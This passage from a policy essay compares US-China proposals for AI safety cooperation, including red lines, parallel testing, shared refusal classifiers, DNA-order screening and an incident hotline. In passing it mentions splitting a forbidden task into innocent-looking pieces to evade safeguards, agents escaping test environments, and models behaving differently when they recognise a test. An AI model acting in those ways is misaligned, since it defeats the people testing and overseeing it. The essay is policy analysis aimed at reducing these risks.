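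The argument is less convincing for open models, because nobody yet knows how to publish a model's weights so that criminals cannot remove its safeguards. Experts could discuss this problem for years without solving it, and it would remain even if China and the United States became allies. Verification is both a technical and a political problem. Close allies need less of it, so distrust between the two countries makes the technical problem harder, but a reliable way to check on a rival would also make political agreement easier.

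Xiao also recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. This is sensible, but the record does not show that such measures prevent agreement. The 2015 cyber agreement followed a threat of sanctions, and the agreement on an incident channel came about two weeks after the accusations against six Chinese companies. Chip restrictions also came just before the Shenzhen summit, which produced no written commitment on AI, though it might have produced none without them. Hostile measures seem more likely to limit what the two governments can agree on than to stop them from meeting.

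## Measures that need little trust

Measures are most likely to survive the rivalry if they benefit a country even when the other side cheats. American and Chinese experts have proposed several such measures for AI, but they disagree about whether the two governments should negotiate limits, agree on rules for emergencies, or just exchange information.

### Three models of cooperation

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the two countries should eventually negotiate limits on their AI, but not yet. He thinks Beijing would not now accept anything that kept it from catching up, and that nobody could verify an agreement if it did. He would first tighten export controls until the American lead, which he puts at eight months, reaches 18 or 24 months. China might then fear American AI enough to want a deal that placed "even modest constraints" on it, and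 would comply because it expected superior American models to detect any cheating. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the words "even modest constraints" as a goal for the present dialogue, which makes McGuire sound more willing to bargain than he is.

McGuire points out that Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union was far behind in warheads at the time, which fits the idea that a weaker rival will bargain. But it kept building, and by the late 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. It is also unclear how a better American model would reveal what was running in a Chinese data centre.

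In a passage that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, Paul Triolo suggests a "crisis management mechanism" meant to limit neither country's progress. The two governments would define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. A red line is conduct that both sides call unacceptable, such as offering the public a model that will guide a novice through making a pathogen. The governments would have to agree on the wording of each red line and on what happens when somebody crosses it.

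*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes the measure that needs the least trust, "AI safety in parallel". Each country does what it thinks its own security requires, regardless of what the other does, and the two share some of what they learn. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the same model and cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a precedent. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce that humans would stay in control of the weapons, but each had already decided on that policy.

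Parallel action does not require either side to believe the other. If Chinese officials say they test their models for a danger, Sheehan would not have the Americans take their word for it. The Americans could ask detailed questions about the tests, which officials who hadn't run them would struggle to answer convincingly. The Americans would learn whether the Chinese understand the danger, but not whether they will act on it. Sheehan concedes that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

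The invented example with 100 attackers suggests that the three models suit different measures. Parallel action is enough for safeguards so easy to adopt that each country gains by adopting them alone. If a country would guard its models only when it expected the other to do the same, red lines or regular technical meetings might well give it enough confidence. The two countries need verifiable limits only for measures so burdensome that each is tempted to leave them to the other.

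*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, favours talks and crisis channels but advises negotiators to avoid binding commitments, and even verifiable metrics, "at all costs". Ruling out metrics seems too strict, because counting how many dangerous requests a public model refuses would give both sides useful information without committing them to anything.

### What rivals can safely share

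In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Better locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer too, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues recall this case in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether each kind of joint work would speed up the development of dangerous AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage.

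Research on verification needs little trust because it seeks ways to prove claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it, and so mostly confirms what a developer has already said. It still carries risks. An inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works, and a partner could hide a flaw in the shared method and use it later to fake compliance. Doing the research openly and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make flaws harder to hide. Written protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, also need little trust because they mostly record what both sides know.

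Shared computers and joint testing are riskier. To find out how much harm a model can do, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing that are valuable in themselves. For example, telling models to "think step by step" once raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A precise test of hacking ability also gives a rival a target for its own models.

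This is awkward, because testing is the subject that Bessent, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander most want the two countries to discuss. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than ability. If one made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the principle helps in choosing topics. Knowing how to confine an AI agent, for example, is of little use to a hacker. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested discussing how to build test environments that an agent can't escape, and how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

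The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) predicts that biological, chemical and nuclear dangers will be easier to discuss than hacking, because neither government wants such weapons to spread and each has accused the other of hacking. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, found some support for this when he asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for value and feasibility. Weapons risks, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined ratings. But the first group, seven former officials, gave only nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software a better than 50% chance of productive talks. The other group, six people from unofficial dialogues, was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of these 13 people through his own contacts, so the poll is better evidence of the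 gap between diplomats and safety experts than of the odds of productive talks.

### Seven proposals compared

The table applies four questions to the main proposals.

| Proposal | What must each side reveal? | Can the other check? | What does a side lose if the other cheats? | Does it work if attackers use a third country's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common safeguards | Little | Yes for open models, partly for closed ones | Little on pathogens, more on hacking | Much less well |
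| Information on people who misuse models | A lot | No | A lot | Partly |
| Test methods | Some | Partly | Little, if they omit sensitive techniques | Yes |
| Emergency contact points | Little until an incident | Yes, with test calls | Little | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little | Yes, with test orders | Some protection | Yes |
| Forbidden cyber targets | Little | Rarely | Possibly a lot | The model makes no difference |
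| UN process on states' duties | Little | Barely | Little | Yes, if other states comply |

Chan proposes common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in hacking, chemistry and biology. China and the US can agree on these without revealing how their filters work, and one American case suggests they could also build the filters separately. According to the Asia Society, the US nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 and helped the company develop a classifier, a program that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. China's own weapons scientists could do the same for a Chinese company without either country revealing secrets. However, a classifier runs on the developer's servers, so it can't screen questions put to a model that people have downloaded.

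Chan also suggests sharing information about people who try to misuse AI, including their prompts, patterns of behaviour and possibly identities. This could expose a gang that spreads its work across American and Chinese models so that neither developer sees the whole plan. It also requires the most trust, partly because neither side could tell what the other was holding back. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards may get past another's, and the recipient of a list of suspects learns whom the sender is watching. China might also ask for the names of Uyghur exiles it considers extremists.

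The measure works better if companies describe a technique, such as splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, without saying who used it. In October Chan recommended "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, possibly from public reports. American developers have some practice at this, since members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about threats and vulnerabilities.

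A good test method works on any developer's model, whereas a safeguard protects only the model it is built into. If a company in a third country published a powerful open model, American and Chinese testers who used the same methods could quickly agree on how dangerous it was.

Screening DNA orders would catch an attacker whichever AI model the attacker had used, provided that the attacker had to buy DNA from a supplier that screens. Biologists routinely buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. O'Hanlon recommends such screening. Governments can check it cheaply by placing test orders. In one FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Suppliers would therefore need to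 screen much better, and those in other countries would need to take part.

In September Xiao proposed that the two countries identify protected categories of infrastructure and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Naming a category, such as hospitals, reveals nothing sensitive, though naming particular buildings would give attackers a list of targets. Xiao offers this as a measure against non-state actors. Criminal gangs won't follow the lists, but governments could use them to commit to leaving hospitals alone and prosecuting anyone who attacks them.

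A voluntary version of this commitment already exists. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Chinese and American ones, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in the networks of energy and water companies to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Kimmel thinks the 2015 US-China agreement on trade secrets was unenforceable because it depended on what a hacker intended, and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A list of forbidden targets avoids this problem if it bans intruding on a hospital's network for any reason, but the two sides would still have to establish who was responsible for an intrusion.

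Zheng would use the United Nations to clarify what states must do to prevent the misuse of AI, and to connect this with existing counterterrorism work. It is the only one of the seven proposals designed to include every country that might supply attackers with a model, but it would probably be the slowest. A clear duty would help most where a government knows about a gang and does nothing. Because Trump rejects global rules on AI, the United States is unlikely to support a new legal duty soon, so for now the process could produce voluntary standards at most.

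### How to design an incident channel

The two governments have agreed to set up an incident channel but have not said publicly how it will work. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of accidental escalation by giving rivals a clearer view of each other. The channel would not restrain either country's AI.

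Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh give the most detailed public design for such a channel in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The channel would be voluntary and would carry technical facts about such events. It would not be used to argue over blame or trade intelligence.

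They want civilian agencies to run it because military lines tend to stop working when relations are bad. Leaders' lines can fail too. They report that Beijing did not answer calls on the hotline between the two capitals after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, far longer than some AI-assisted attacks take.

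Elmgren and Koh consider an arrangement that would pair diplomats with technical staff on each side. The American participants would come from the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Chinese participants from the foreign ministry and the internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh would also keep the communication line in use between emergencies, so that the people answering it know each other and someone notices if it stops working.

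The threshold for an alert is harder to settle. According to a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the threshold alone. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) advises against formally reporting every anomaly, near miss or false alarm, although some of these still matter for safety. The two governments could discuss those at regular meetings and keep the channel for emergencies.

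### A bank attack made to look Chinese

Chan argues for a hotline on the grounds that a non-state actor might attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other. This design handles that case badly. Hackers have done something similar. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained forged traces of a North Korean group, but the United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack.

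Suppose a criminal gang shuts down the payment system of a large American bank. The gang uses an open Chinese model, rents servers in Shanghai, works Beijing office hours and leaves Chinese comments in its code. In the first hour, the bank knows that payments have stopped and that the traffic comes from China. It may not know whether the attackers used AI, so it could not use a channel reserved for confirmed AI incidents. The channel's rules should therefore allow alerts about suspected AI incidents.

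An American officer sends Beijing the time of the attack, the server addresses and a short description. This reveals that the Americans have traced the traffic that far, which is a small loss. Chinese officials can find out who rented the servers, order the hosting company to preserve its records and disconnect the machines. They can also check whether Chinese banks are under attack from the same addresses. All this could happen within a day if an official with authority answered the message. Disconnecting the servers might slow the attack even if nobody learned who was behind it.

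The channel could not establish that the Chinese government was innocent. The government would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, so the Americans would learn almost nothing from a denial. The officials who answer may also not know what their own intelligence services are doing. Server records are better evidence, because the Americans can compare them with the bank's own, and a forger would have to guess what the bank had recorded. But genuine records might show only that someone paid with a stolen card from a third country. The police would then have to find that person, which could take months.

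In the meantime, if Beijing disconnects the servers and hands over records that match, a US president under pressure to retaliate has a reason to wait a few days. Silence from Beijing would be weak evidence of guilt, since it has ignored such calls before for political reasons.

The case also shows a problem with keeping blame out of the channel. Elmgren and Koh would handle outside the channel any clearly adversarial incident that one side attributes to a state. If an attack is made to look Chinese, the Americans may at first attribute it to China, and a careless reading of this rule would then close the channel just when it could prevent a mistake. A better rule would let the two sides exchange any facts that bear on the source, including who rented a server, without requiring them to agree on a culprit.

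### False and late alerts

In the spring of 2026, an AI chatbot led American military analysts to believe that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, according to a CNN report relayed by Huxiu. Aircraft had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. A channel between Washington and Beijing could have helped explain the mistake if the boarding had gone ahead, but it probably would not have prevented the boarding, because asking Beijing about the cargo would have revealed the operation. If Washington had sent Beijing an alert based on the chatbot's claim, Chinese officials would have had good reason to doubt the next alert.

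Even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a country examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are serious. Its software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 100. The country would then send Beijing about two alerts a week, and only one in 12 would be real. A duty officer there would soon stop treating them as urgent. If analysts checked each alert first and removed 95% of the false ones, about five false alerts would remain alongside the nine real ones. But if the checks took two days, the alerts would arrive too late to prevent any damage.

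Late alerts cause suspicion as well as damage. Suppose Chinese officials learned on Monday that a gang was using servers in Shanghai to attack an American bank, but told Washington only on Thursday, after the bank had found out for itself. Americans might conclude that Beijing had been protecting the gang, even if the officials had only been checking their facts. One remedy is for officials to send a first alert within an hour or so, state how sure they are, and correct it later without embarrassment.

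In October, a Chinese state-linked account proposed penalties for failing to report, but these would probably make this worse. Governments would report everything if they were penalised for silence, and would wait too long if they were penalised for false alarms. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, instead proposes joint reviews after incidents, within a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea. In a review of the bank attack, each side could explain what it had known at each hour and why it had waited. The Americans still might not believe China's explanation, but they would know which office had held up the message and could ask for a quicker route next time.
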